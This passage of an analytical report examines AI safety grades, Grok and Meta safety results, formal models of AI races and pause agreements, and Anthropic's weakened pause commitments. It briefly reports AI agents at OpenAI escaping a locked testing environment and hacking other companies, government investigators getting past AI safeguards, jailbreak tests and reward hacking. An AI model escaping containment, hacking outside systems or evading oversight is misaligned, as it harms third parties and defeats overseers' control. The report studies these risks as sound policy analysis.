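| Helps with harmful or borderline hacking requests | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Refuses dangerous biology requests | 97.9% | 100% |
| Lies under pressure | 0.67% | 1.90% |
| Mishandles conversations about self-harm | 0.50% | 0.84% |

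These results are good if accurate, though Grok 4.6 got worse on three of the six measures. SpaceXAI also reports that on HackerBench, a test it wrote itself, GPT-5.6 Sol helped with 35.7% of the hacking requests and Claude Opus 4.8 with 22.8%, which would make Grok far stricter than its rivals. But a company can adjust its safeguards until they do well on its own test. Some of the requests are also borderline, and a rival may have chosen to answer them because defenders ask the same things. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company claimed a record on HackerBench for Grok 4.7 as well.

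The cards have gaps. SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.6 falls below its thresholds for dangerous knowledge, but gives no figure for those thresholds, and neither does the December framework. Both cards report how well Grok does AI research, which the Index reviewers had wanted, but SpaceXAI presents the results as a selling point rather than a risk. For example, an early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours trying 297 ways to speed up its own software, and three of the resulting changes are now used in serving customers. Neither card reports a test for whether Grok would sabotage such work or evade oversight. Both models produce only text, so the cards don't cover the image generator behind the January scandal.

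Outsiders checked a little of this. Scale AI ran the test of nuclear and radiological requests, on which Grok 4.6 responded correctly 97.9% of the time. Unnamed evaluators tested a version without safeguards and confirmed SpaceXAI's findings on hacking ability. That ability is now considerable. Without safeguards, Grok 4.6 reproduced 79.7% of the known software flaws in a test called CyberGym, compared with 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The reason xAI gave in December for having no special protection against hacking probably no longer holds, and SpaceXAI has since added some.

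Independent tests of earlier Grok models were much less favorable. *A Safety Report* tested five language models with jailbreak attacks and scored each on its worst case. GPT-5.2 did best, with 82% of its answers safe, while Grok 4.1 Fast was among the weakest. xAI had reported doing safety tests and using input filters for Grok 4.1, so the company's own results can look better than an outsider's. Grok 4.5 and 4.6 may have improved, but showing that would take a similar outside test.

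Weak safeguards aren't unique to xAI. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes how investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got past the safeguards of four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive.

### Meta improved while catching up

Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta's grade rose from D to D+ and its rank from sixth to fourth. In the same period it released Muse Spark, ending a lag that had reached 19 months. Meta had published a fuller safety framework, with more detail on how someone might misuse a model. It had also run more internal and external tests and extended its rewards for reporting flaws to cover catastrophic risks. The reviewers noticed that the company took such risks more seriously after its change of leadership.

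Meta's D+ is still a poor grade. Like every company outside the top three, Meta got an F for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems more capable than people. The reviewers thought its framework was weak on chemical and biological threats and found that the board has no power over releases. They also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. Meta rose two places in the ranking partly because xAI and Z.ai fell.

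Even so, Meta got from Llama 4 to near the frontier in about a year and improved its safety grade during that time. The extra safety work didn't prevent a quick recovery, though Meta might have gone faster without it.

### Whether neglecting safety saves time

Neglecting safety should save some time. Testing can delay a launch, problems found in testing delay it further, and testing uses people and chips that could be doing other research. If xAI had waited to release Grok 4 until its model card was ready, the model would have come out on 20 August 2025, nearly two weeks after GPT-5, and would have missed its four weeks at the top of the Artificial Analysis index. This example probably overstates the time saved, because xAI could have written the card faster if the launch had depended on it.

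A launch delay doesn't slow research, however, because the developer can train the next model while it tests the current one. If every release is delayed six weeks, each model comes out six weeks later than it could have, but the delay doesn't grow.

Diverting staff and chips to safety does slow research, and the lost time accumulates. If safety took 6% of a company's research staff, as well as the 6% of R&D compute that Anthropic estimated for itself, progress would be about 6% slower by Greenblatt's formula. The company would lose roughly three weeks a year to a rival that did no safety work. xAI's lag grew to about seven months between July 2025 and March 2026. On these figures, the time xAI saved on safety was small compared with the time it lost for other reasons.

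The true cost may be even lower, because some safety work also improves products. SpaceXAI's list of Grok's coding abilities includes a test of whether the model truthfully reports the work it has done. The company's benchmark of AI research skills includes diagnosing reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Safety researchers study both problems, and a developer that ignored them would have a worse coding tool.

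Testing also seems to fit into a fast schedule. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 five weeks after Grok 4.5 and published results from more than a dozen safety tests on launch day. Most were automated tests, which take hours or days. Human uplift trials, which compare what people can do with and without a model's help, take far longer. According to the Future of Life Institute, no company had run one for the flagship models it graded, and almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of a model finished only after its staff had begun using it widely. Skipping safety tests therefore saves a reckless entrant less time relative to the leaders than one might expect, because the leaders also skip the slowest work.

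A cautious developer gives up the most when it withholds a model. In April 2026, Anthropic described the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview but did not release the model to the public. About two months later, it released Fable 5, a related model with safeguards. A less scrupulous rival could have sold the first model immediately, and would have looked two months closer to the frontier, or further ahead of it. But Anthropic could still use Mythos for its own research, so it lost mainly revenue and publicity rather than progress.

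Neglecting safety may also hurt a company. The former xAI employees said the lack of safety standards was one reason people became disillusioned, which is a serious problem for a company short of good researchers. Osmani praises Grok 4.5 as an engineering achievement but notes that some users won't adopt it because of who controls it. In August, Hall described SpaceXAI as repairing Grok's reputation. These anecdotes don't show how many customers or researchers the scandals drove away. The same former employees also complained that xAI only copied its rivals, which might have made them leave anyway. And some customers may like looser rules. According to the Index, xAI has promised to supply military AI "without ideological constraints".

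### Why nine companies can't show cause

The three companies with the best safety grades have also led in capability for most of the time since 2022. If grades and capability were unrelated, the same three of nine companies would come top on both about once in 84 times, so the link is probably not a coincidence.

The link between safety practice and capability may still not be causal. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have had years to hire safety researchers and the money to pay them, and the same advantages help explain why they lead. Capability could also improve safety practice, since a company that is ahead can more easily delay a launch by a few weeks, while one that is behind is tempted to cut corners. Good management might also produce both.

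Below the top three, the link between safety scores and capability mostly disappears. In the summer of 2026, Alibaba was 4.9 months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index with a safety score of 0.87, Meta was 5.9 months behind with 1.32, SpaceXAI 6.2 with 0.65, and DeepSeek 6.2 with 0.47. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) shows Grok 4.6 level with GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index, which means that SpaceXAI, with an F for safety, had caught up with OpenAI, which had a C, on that index. This suggests at least that a failing safety grade doesn't prevent a company from reaching the frontier.

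Following one company over time doesn't isolate the effect of safety work, because other things tend to change at the same time. Meta improved its safety work in the same months that it replaced its leaders, researchers and training methods. SpaceXAI began publishing longer cards just as it gained Cursor's data and staff. To isolate the effect, we would need several pairs of companies with similar money, chips and talent but different attitudes to risk. Meta and xAI are the only pair that comes close, and they ended up about equally far behind.

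Developers could answer much of this question by publishing how many days safety tests delayed each release and how many of their researchers worked on those tests.

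## Formal models of a race with a fast follower

Researchers use mathematical models to study how a careless newcomer affects everyone else's safety, because real companies differ in too many ways at once to isolate that effect. In a model, they can change one thing, such as the number of competitors or the follower's supply of chips, and keep the rest fixed.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

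A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues solved for the equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own safety level. The result depends on what the teams know.

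| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | µ / (e × n) |
| Only its own capability, x | x / (e × n − e + 1) |
| Everybody's capability | Δ / e, where Δ is the winner's lead over the runner-up |

With µ = 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No knowledge | Own capability only | Everybody's capability |
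|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

In this model, adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, because precautions only matter to a team if it wins, and each team wins less often. But when µ is large and teams know only their own capability, adding teams reduces the danger, because the winner is then more likely to be capable enough to win even while taking precautions. Higher enmity (e) always raises the danger or leaves it unchanged. The danger is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everybody's depends on µ and e.

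When everybody's capability is public, a follower can make the leader less safe just by getting closer. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the safety level also falls to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

How much this matters for AI companies depends on how much time they save by skipping safety. By the estimates given earlier, safety work slows a company by roughly three weeks a year, while xAI's lag grew by about seven months for other reasons. That suggests a µ of around 10. With two teams and e = 1, the chance of disaster at µ = 10 is zero, 1% or 10%, depending on what the teams know. But the three-week estimate covers the safety work companies do now, and complete precautions might take far longer.

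### Uncertain races and desperate followers

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. Their two competitors are states, and the probability that state 1 wins is

e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

Here k₁ and k₂ are the scores, and m is the race's decisiveness. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m = 1 and 98% of the time if m = 20.

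More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small advantage gained by cutting corners is more likely to settle the outcome. Publishing every state's capability is riskier than keeping it private only when decisiveness is high (above about 6 in the main example). In less decisive races, publishing is safer, because a state that can see it is far behind has little reason to take risks.

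Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the risk of disaster. This assumption fits AI companies better, because the company in second place also trains and sells powerful models. The more the loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, since each side gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

Unlike the previous two models, the one in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets a follower catch up over time. The follower cuts corners on safety if it is hostile to the leader and close enough to have a chance of winning, but waits if it is far behind or only moderately hostile. When a follower is cutting corners, the shared risk falls if it draws level with the leader. So catching up doesn't always make a race more dangerous, and the danger may be greatest when the follower is just behind.

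*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides a little experimental evidence on this. Paired volunteers repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately but raised the player's own chance of a setback. The results supported neither of the preregistered hypotheses. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 players, people were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so.

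The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, was weaker. It was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). The setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people treat a shared danger.

### A follower that learns from the leader

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the catching up itself, month by month. His leader and follower are countries. He measures capability on an index that starts at 0, for AI that can automate machine learning engineering, and ends at 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months. The follower's progress is

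monthly progress = a × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − F_B)

The first part is the follower's own research and the second is spillover from the leader.

| Term | Meaning | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| F, F_B | Capability of the leader and the follower | 0 and −0.0585 |
| a | Speed of the follower's own research at capability 0, before any growth in compute | 0.0016 a month |
| e^(γt) | Growth in research capacity after t months; it doubles every year | 1 |
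| φ(F_B)/φ(0) | How much the follower's own AI speeds up its research; rises tenfold between 0 and 1 | 0.87 |
| δ | Share of the gap that spillover closes each month | 0.106 |

In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only once a year because Gan assumes that quadrupling compute doubles research speed. Spillover stops if the follower catches up with the leader.

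In the first month the gap is 0.0585, so spillover adds 0.106 × 0.0585, or about 0.0062, to the follower's progress. The follower's own research adds 0.0016 × 0.87, or about 0.0014. Spillover therefore provides 81% of the follower's progress that month.

If the leader stops completely, a follower that starts six months behind still needs 12 months to catch up. Solving the equation month by month shows why.

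| Month | Gap | Spillover per month | Own research per month | Spillover's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 | 0.0062 | 0.0014 | 81% |
| 3 | 0.038 | 0.0041 | 0.0018 | 70% |
| 6 | 0.023 | 0.0024 | 0.0022 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.010 | 0.0011 | 0.0027 | 29% |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.0032 | 0% |

Spillover fades because it closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, so the follower has less left to learn as it approaches the leader. The follower's own research more than doubles over the year, but its total progress still falls by more than half.

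If the follower's own research stayed at a constant speed r, the time to close a gap G would be (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/r). With the starting values, this is about 16 months, and growing compute shortens it to 12.

The result changes completely for a follower with a lot of compute. Gan kept the follower's lag at six months and varied its compute. He reports research capacity, which the table below converts into compute.

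| Follower's research compute, compared with the leader's | Spillover's initial share | Time to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 7–8% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 18% | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 50% | None | 6.0 months |
| 100% | None | 4.4 months |

A follower with as much compute as the leader needs 4.4 months, even without spillover. This is less than its six-month lag because compute has grown since the leader made the same progress. If the follower also had the original rate of spillover, it would need about 3.7 months by the equation.

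A leader that keeps going is much harder to catch. In an uninterrupted race, the original follower has cut its lag only from six months to about five by the time the leader finishes, and its capability is about 0.35. A follower with equal compute and no spillover is less than two months behind at that point, but its capability is only 0.61, because the leader gains almost 40% of the index in roughly the last two months. A company could therefore be fewer months behind the leader than before even as the gap in their models' capabilities grows.

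### A leader that slows alone

If the leader slows down but does not stop, the follower eventually overtakes it only if the follower's research is faster. Once the two are level, both get the same benefit from better AI, so the leader stays ahead if it has at least as much research compute as the follower.

The leader can easily stay ahead of the original follower. It normally uses half of its compute for capability research, but could cut that to just under 0.9% and still keep its lead. If it used 0.5% for capability research and 25% for safety research, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. Against a follower with equal compute, the leader would need to use at least 50% for capability research, which is its full speed. It would then eventually lose the lead if it slowed down for good, unless it finished the race first.

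A leader that stays ahead also isn't necessarily safe, because a smaller gap leaves it less time to respond if it changes its mind. At the 0.85% share Gan reports as the minimum for finishing first, the leader needs almost 47 months to finish, and the follower catches up just as the leader finishes.

Gan also estimates the chance of a global catastrophe under various rules for the leader, while the follower races at full speed. In his model, each country creates danger both by using powerful models and by training stronger ones. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers, but Gan assumes the follower gains it at half the leader's normal rate. In his main version, the danger from both countries ends when the first one finishes, while in the other version both countries continue to the end.

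| Leader's policy | Catastrophe, if the first to finish ends the danger | Part caused by the follower | Catastrophe, if both continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with safety research | 29% | 10% | 94% |
| 5% of compute on capability and 25% on safety | 41% | 31% | 86% |
| 25% on safety, taken from customers' compute | 57% | 16% | 99% |
| Researchers may use only older models | 87% | 36% | 97% |
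| Limit on monthly risk | 97% | 47% | 99% |

The last two rules make the world less safe in the main version, although each makes the leader's own AI safer when there is no follower. The risk limit, for example, cuts the chance that the leader alone causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But it slows the leader most at the end, when its models are most dangerous, which gives a less careful follower time to reach that stage too.

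Moving compute from serving customers to safety research avoids this problem because it doesn't slow the leader. Reserving a fixed 5% of research compute for safety does slow the leader, but it spreads the delay over the whole period.

The finding that some domestic safety rules backfire depends on the leader being able to end the danger from the follower by finishing first, for example by using its AI to intervene. If both countries instead continue to the end, the risk limit makes no visible difference and the restriction to older models helps slightly. The benefit of pausing alone depends heavily on the same assumption. A 12-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe by 51 percentage points in the main version, but by five if both countries continue to the end.

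### An agreement to pause

If both countries pause, neither falls behind, but each may be tempted to cheat. Gan's main result is that cheating gets easier during the pause, even though the gap in capability stays the same, because compute keeps growing and a secret programme that starts later needs less time. The follower could catch the paused leader in 12 months if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started a year later and 5.7 months if it started after two years. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would therefore expose a programme begun on the first day before it caught up, but would be too slow for one begun a year later.

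He then asks how much monitoring the countries would pay for. In his example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a pause that both respect, 3.2 from cheating if the other doesn't respond, 1.0 from an open race and 0.6 from waiting while the other advances. A country caught cheating in time gets 1.0, because the other side restarts. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%.

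With a 12-month window, the required monitoring costs each country 0.86. Pausing is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, so both will accept that cost. After two years, the window is less than half as long and the cost has risen to 1.80, so neither will. The agreement breaks down at month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to at least month 31.8, and doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting.

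If the follower is six months behind and has as much compute as the leader, its window is already 4.4 months at the start, so no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost. At half that cost an agreement could begin, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months. A follower with abundant compute therefore makes it harder for an agreement to last and for the leader to slow down alone.

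The date of 18.9 months comes from payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. When he replaced the game's risks with those from his own simulation, the agreement worked only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, an open race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, so its threat to restart is not credible. Gan also assumes that a country loses its position as soon as a rival passes its frozen capability. If only finishing first matters, cheating achieves little in this model, because a leader that restarts after the full 36-month pause still finishes ahead of a follower that cheated from the beginning.

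His follower also races whatever the leader does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms each choose how fast to advance while a safe level of capability rises steadily. If either firm exceeds the safe level, both risk a disaster that ends their profits. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind the paper studies, and when it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium.

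Even in the restrained equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up, which supports Gan's assumption. But the leader in that equilibrium pauses once it is some way ahead, and firms that are level can pause together. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their best models for a while, as AI developers do.

The follower in that model joins the pause because it knows a disaster would ruin it too, but an entrant whose owner doubts the danger might not. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that suspect their rival will never stop. In the simplest case, even two sensible firms race until disaster strikes if the suspicion is strong enough, so a reputation for recklessness can do as much harm as actual recklessness. Better monitoring usually helps, but it can backfire at intermediate levels of trust, because each firm then loses less by waiting until it sees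 the other stop.

### Rivals in the same country

Late entrants such as SpaceX and Meta compete mainly with companies in their own country, so their government could bind them all with a single rule. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this case. In the model, each lab chooses how much of its compute it devotes to capability research. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any lab ruins them all. Each lab counts only its own share of the harm from going faster, so it goes faster than the labs would choose as a group.

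In his main example, three competing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint value, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%. If only one lab adopted the rule's pace, the other two would cut the share of their compute they use for research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would then fall to 57%, achieving 27% of the reduction expected if the rule bound all three labs.

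A fourth lab raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 81% and shortens the race to under 15 months. With only two labs, the chance is 53%. These figures assume that adding labs doesn't change the industry's total danger at any given research share. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, labs may slow down as more of them enter, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

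In this model, if every lab published its findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule, because no lab could get ahead by going faster. Real spillover is partial and slow, so some of the reason to race would remain. In Gan's model of two countries, more spillover shortens the time in which the follower can catch a halted leader. The two results are compatible because the first concerns a lab's reason to race and the second concerns how far a leader can safely slow down.

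The labs in this model are identical and choose only once how much of their compute to spend on research, so none of them starts behind or catches up. Gan also set the strength of competition so that three labs would choose to spend 50%, which makes the racing speed an input. If the period of rapid progress lasted less than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12%, no strength of competition would reproduce that speed.

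### How well the follower's numbers fit

The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments that the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, made for a scenario. The 81% spillover figure is the value that makes the equation fit them, so it isn't evidence that followers get most of their progress from leaders. In Gan's simpler version with constant research speeds, shortening the lead from six months to four raises the spillover share from 80% to 94%, while lengthening it to eight months lowers the share to 58%.

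A six-month lag is reasonable, since measured lags often fall between four and eight months. The 12-month figure is much harder to check, because no leading developer has stopped working on new models. The closest case is probably GPT-4's year at the top of Epoch AI's index, but OpenAI was still doing so that year, and Anthropic was increasing its spending quickly.

Gan's original follower also has far fewer resources than the companies in question. Its own research equals what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI had 35 to 40% as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. In Gan's table, a company with that share would catch a halted leader in six to eight months, which is a better guide for a well-funded entrant than 12 months.

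The model also assumes that the follower learns about safety more slowly than the leader, which fits SpaceXAI's record better than a careful entrant's. If the follower learns as fast as the leader normally does, and both countries continue to the end, the chance of catastrophe after a long pause by the leader is 62% instead of 94%. Doubling the full-speed period to 36 months barely changes when an agreement breaks down (month 19.1 instead of 18.9). But it makes a pause by the leader alone less useful, leaving a 49% chance of catastrophe instead of 29%.

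Two of Gan's results hold in every version where the follower starts six months behind. More compute shortens the time the follower needs to catch a halted leader, and that time shrinks further during a pause. Both results follow from the basic assumption that more compute means faster research.

xAI's history is awkward for that assumption. In Gan's equation, a follower with plenty of compute gains on the leader in months even without spillover. But xAI fell behind while its computing power was growing fast. The equation has no term for losing researchers, lacking good coding data or leaving chips idle. A modeller could add a number for how well each company turns compute into progress, but the regression by Mertens and colleagues is too imprecise to supply one for xAI.

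## How the leading developers have responded

Anthropic hoped other companies would copy the safety framework it published in September 2023, and some did. But by the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their promises to stop if a model became too dangerous, and some gave competition as a reason. In September 2026, Musk endorsed a proposal for developers to slow down together, and nine days later SpaceXAI released another model.

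### Whether a careful leader pulls others up

In a review of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) calls its theory a "race to the top." It had hoped rivals would write similar policies, which might become industry standards and then laws. It also planned to act if a model crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic would then add safeguards to its own products and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.

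OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within a few months, and some companies built filters like Anthropic's for bioweapon requests. The claim that they followed Anthropic's example is Anthropic's own, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety researchers who might have written frameworks anyway. But the speed of adoption suggests that the example mattered.

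Tests for dangerous capabilities mostly failed to give a clear warning. Anthropic's models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. A sceptical rival could look at the same evidence and see no reason to change.

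The practices that spread were also fairly cheap. Anthropic says it could introduce its bioweapon safeguards on its own at a reasonable cost, but it doubts that one company could meet the stricter levels it had planned. It cites a RAND report on protecting models from theft, which describes its own highest security standard as "currently not possible".

Critics reply that a careful company has this influence only while it stays at the frontier, and that staying there makes everyone go faster. Amodei concedes the point about speed. Karpf adds that Anthropic was boasting to investors of a $30 trillion potential market while its chief executive warned about commercial incentives. Anthropic's products also directly help companies trying to catch up, since xAI's engineers wrote code with Claude and several Chinese labs allegedly trained models on Claude's answers.

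We can't observe how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic. Its restraint made little difference when it was small, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT while Anthropic was still holding back its first Claude. Anthropic probably affects the pace much more now that it is one of the companies others are trying to catch up with.

### How the promise to pause became conditional

Anthropic's original policy promised to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Kaplan told TIME that stopping wouldn't have helped anyone, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes the reason: it made no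 sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the same argument at more length. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

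Anthropic still promises unconditionally to keep or improve its existing bioweapon protections, and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. It also sets public goals for its safety work, but says these aren't hard commitments. It no longer promises on its own to wait until it can make a strong argument that its most powerful models won't cause a catastrophe.

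An appendix lists three situations in which competitors' behaviour changes what Anthropic must do.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
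| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' level of risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model as, roughly, one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, which suggests that the company was near this threshold by October 2026, although METR wasn't applying Anthropic's definition.

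A single careless entrant can void both of Anthropic's promises to delay. If the entrant will soon have a highly capable model, Anthropic isn't far enough ahead for the first promise to apply. If the entrant also can't show that its risks are contained, the second doesn't apply either. An entrant that is further behind can have the same effect, because Anthropic needs clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, and it can't see what rivals have built but not released. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

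The appendix was still in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It could help if rivals respond to it, because a company that proves its models are safe gives Anthropic a reason to be equally careful. But rivals would have to publish convincing evidence, and xAI didn't even answer the Safety Index's latest survey.

The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four now make the pledge depend on what competitors do. The Index reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks generally. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, said companies were now planning to release systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe. His claim goes further than Anthropic's text, which allows the company to proceed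 without proof of safety but includes no plan to release a model it knows to be unsafe.

The reviewers' other complaints suggest that the pledges were never very secure, because the people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who decide whether to keep them are also competing to lead in AI. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. The institute couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind can stop a deployment without the executives' agreement.

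### Cause or justification?

When Anthropic changed its policy, no late entrant with little safety culture was leading AI development. By March 2026 xAI was about seven months behind the frontier, and Meta hadn't released a new model since April 2025. The competitors "blazing ahead" were presumably OpenAI and Google, which have the best safety grades after Anthropic's. The policy says that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

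The fear was reasonable, though, because Grok 4 had led one respected index only seven months earlier, and xAI had released it without a safety report. A company that expects to break a promise in some situation should probably say so in advance.

Anthropic also gives reasons unrelated to careless newcomers: the tests were ambiguous, American politics had turned against regulation, and the strictest safeguards were too much for one company to manage alone. None of these would force a company without rivals to drop a promise to pause, because it could wait for better tests and safeguards. The argument therefore depends on competition, but competition from the other leading developers would have been enough to support it.

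Money may also have influenced the decision. Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast, so even a short pause would have been expensive. On this evidence, the prospect of a careless entrant looks more like a justification for the change than its cause. SpaceXAI and Meta recovered afterwards, which has made the justification stronger than it was in February.

After dropping the promise, Anthropic still showed restraint by withholding Mythos Preview from the public. But it kept using the model for research, and the promise had covered development as well as release.

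### Proposals to slow down together

In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI, because AI systems might soon design their own successors. Anthropic wrote that one lab could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" because it would mainly change who was in front. It added that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

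That would require several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. They would also have to check on each other, and according to the essay, a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. SpaceX and Meta could hardly hide data centres that draw a gigawatt, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether the chips inside were serving customers or training the next model.

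Sceptics questioned the danger and the motive. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) describes the essay as a more reasonable-sounding version of earlier alarms, and notes that predictions of mass unemployment hadn't come true either. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days earlier. The timing is ambiguous, since talk of a pause might impress investors or frighten them.

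An incident at OpenAI accidentally tested the claim that no developer can stop alone. In July, the company disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes this more narrowly as a pause in parts of its frontier development.

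OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and led Epoch AI's index that month. The pause had evidently not put OpenAI behind, even though SpaceXAI and Meta both released stronger models in August. But the pause must have been short, and may have been partial, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if a leader stopped for six months. In Gan's model, a follower with xAI's share of the leader's compute would catch up in about that time.

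### Who signed and who answered

On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The letter does not call for a slowdown yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi considers that distinction essential to its success. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more than 1,200 signatories by the following day.

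A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from 28 July has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. thezvi quotes a count from that evening, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. The companies' safety grades follow the same order, but three companies are too few to prove a connection.

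The July copy lists nobody from xAI or SpaceX. Two days later, Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) mentioned xAI employees among 1,273 signatories. Both could be right if a few people signed in between. Either way, SpaceXAI was barely represented, and its staff may have declined to sign because they disagreed or feared for their jobs.

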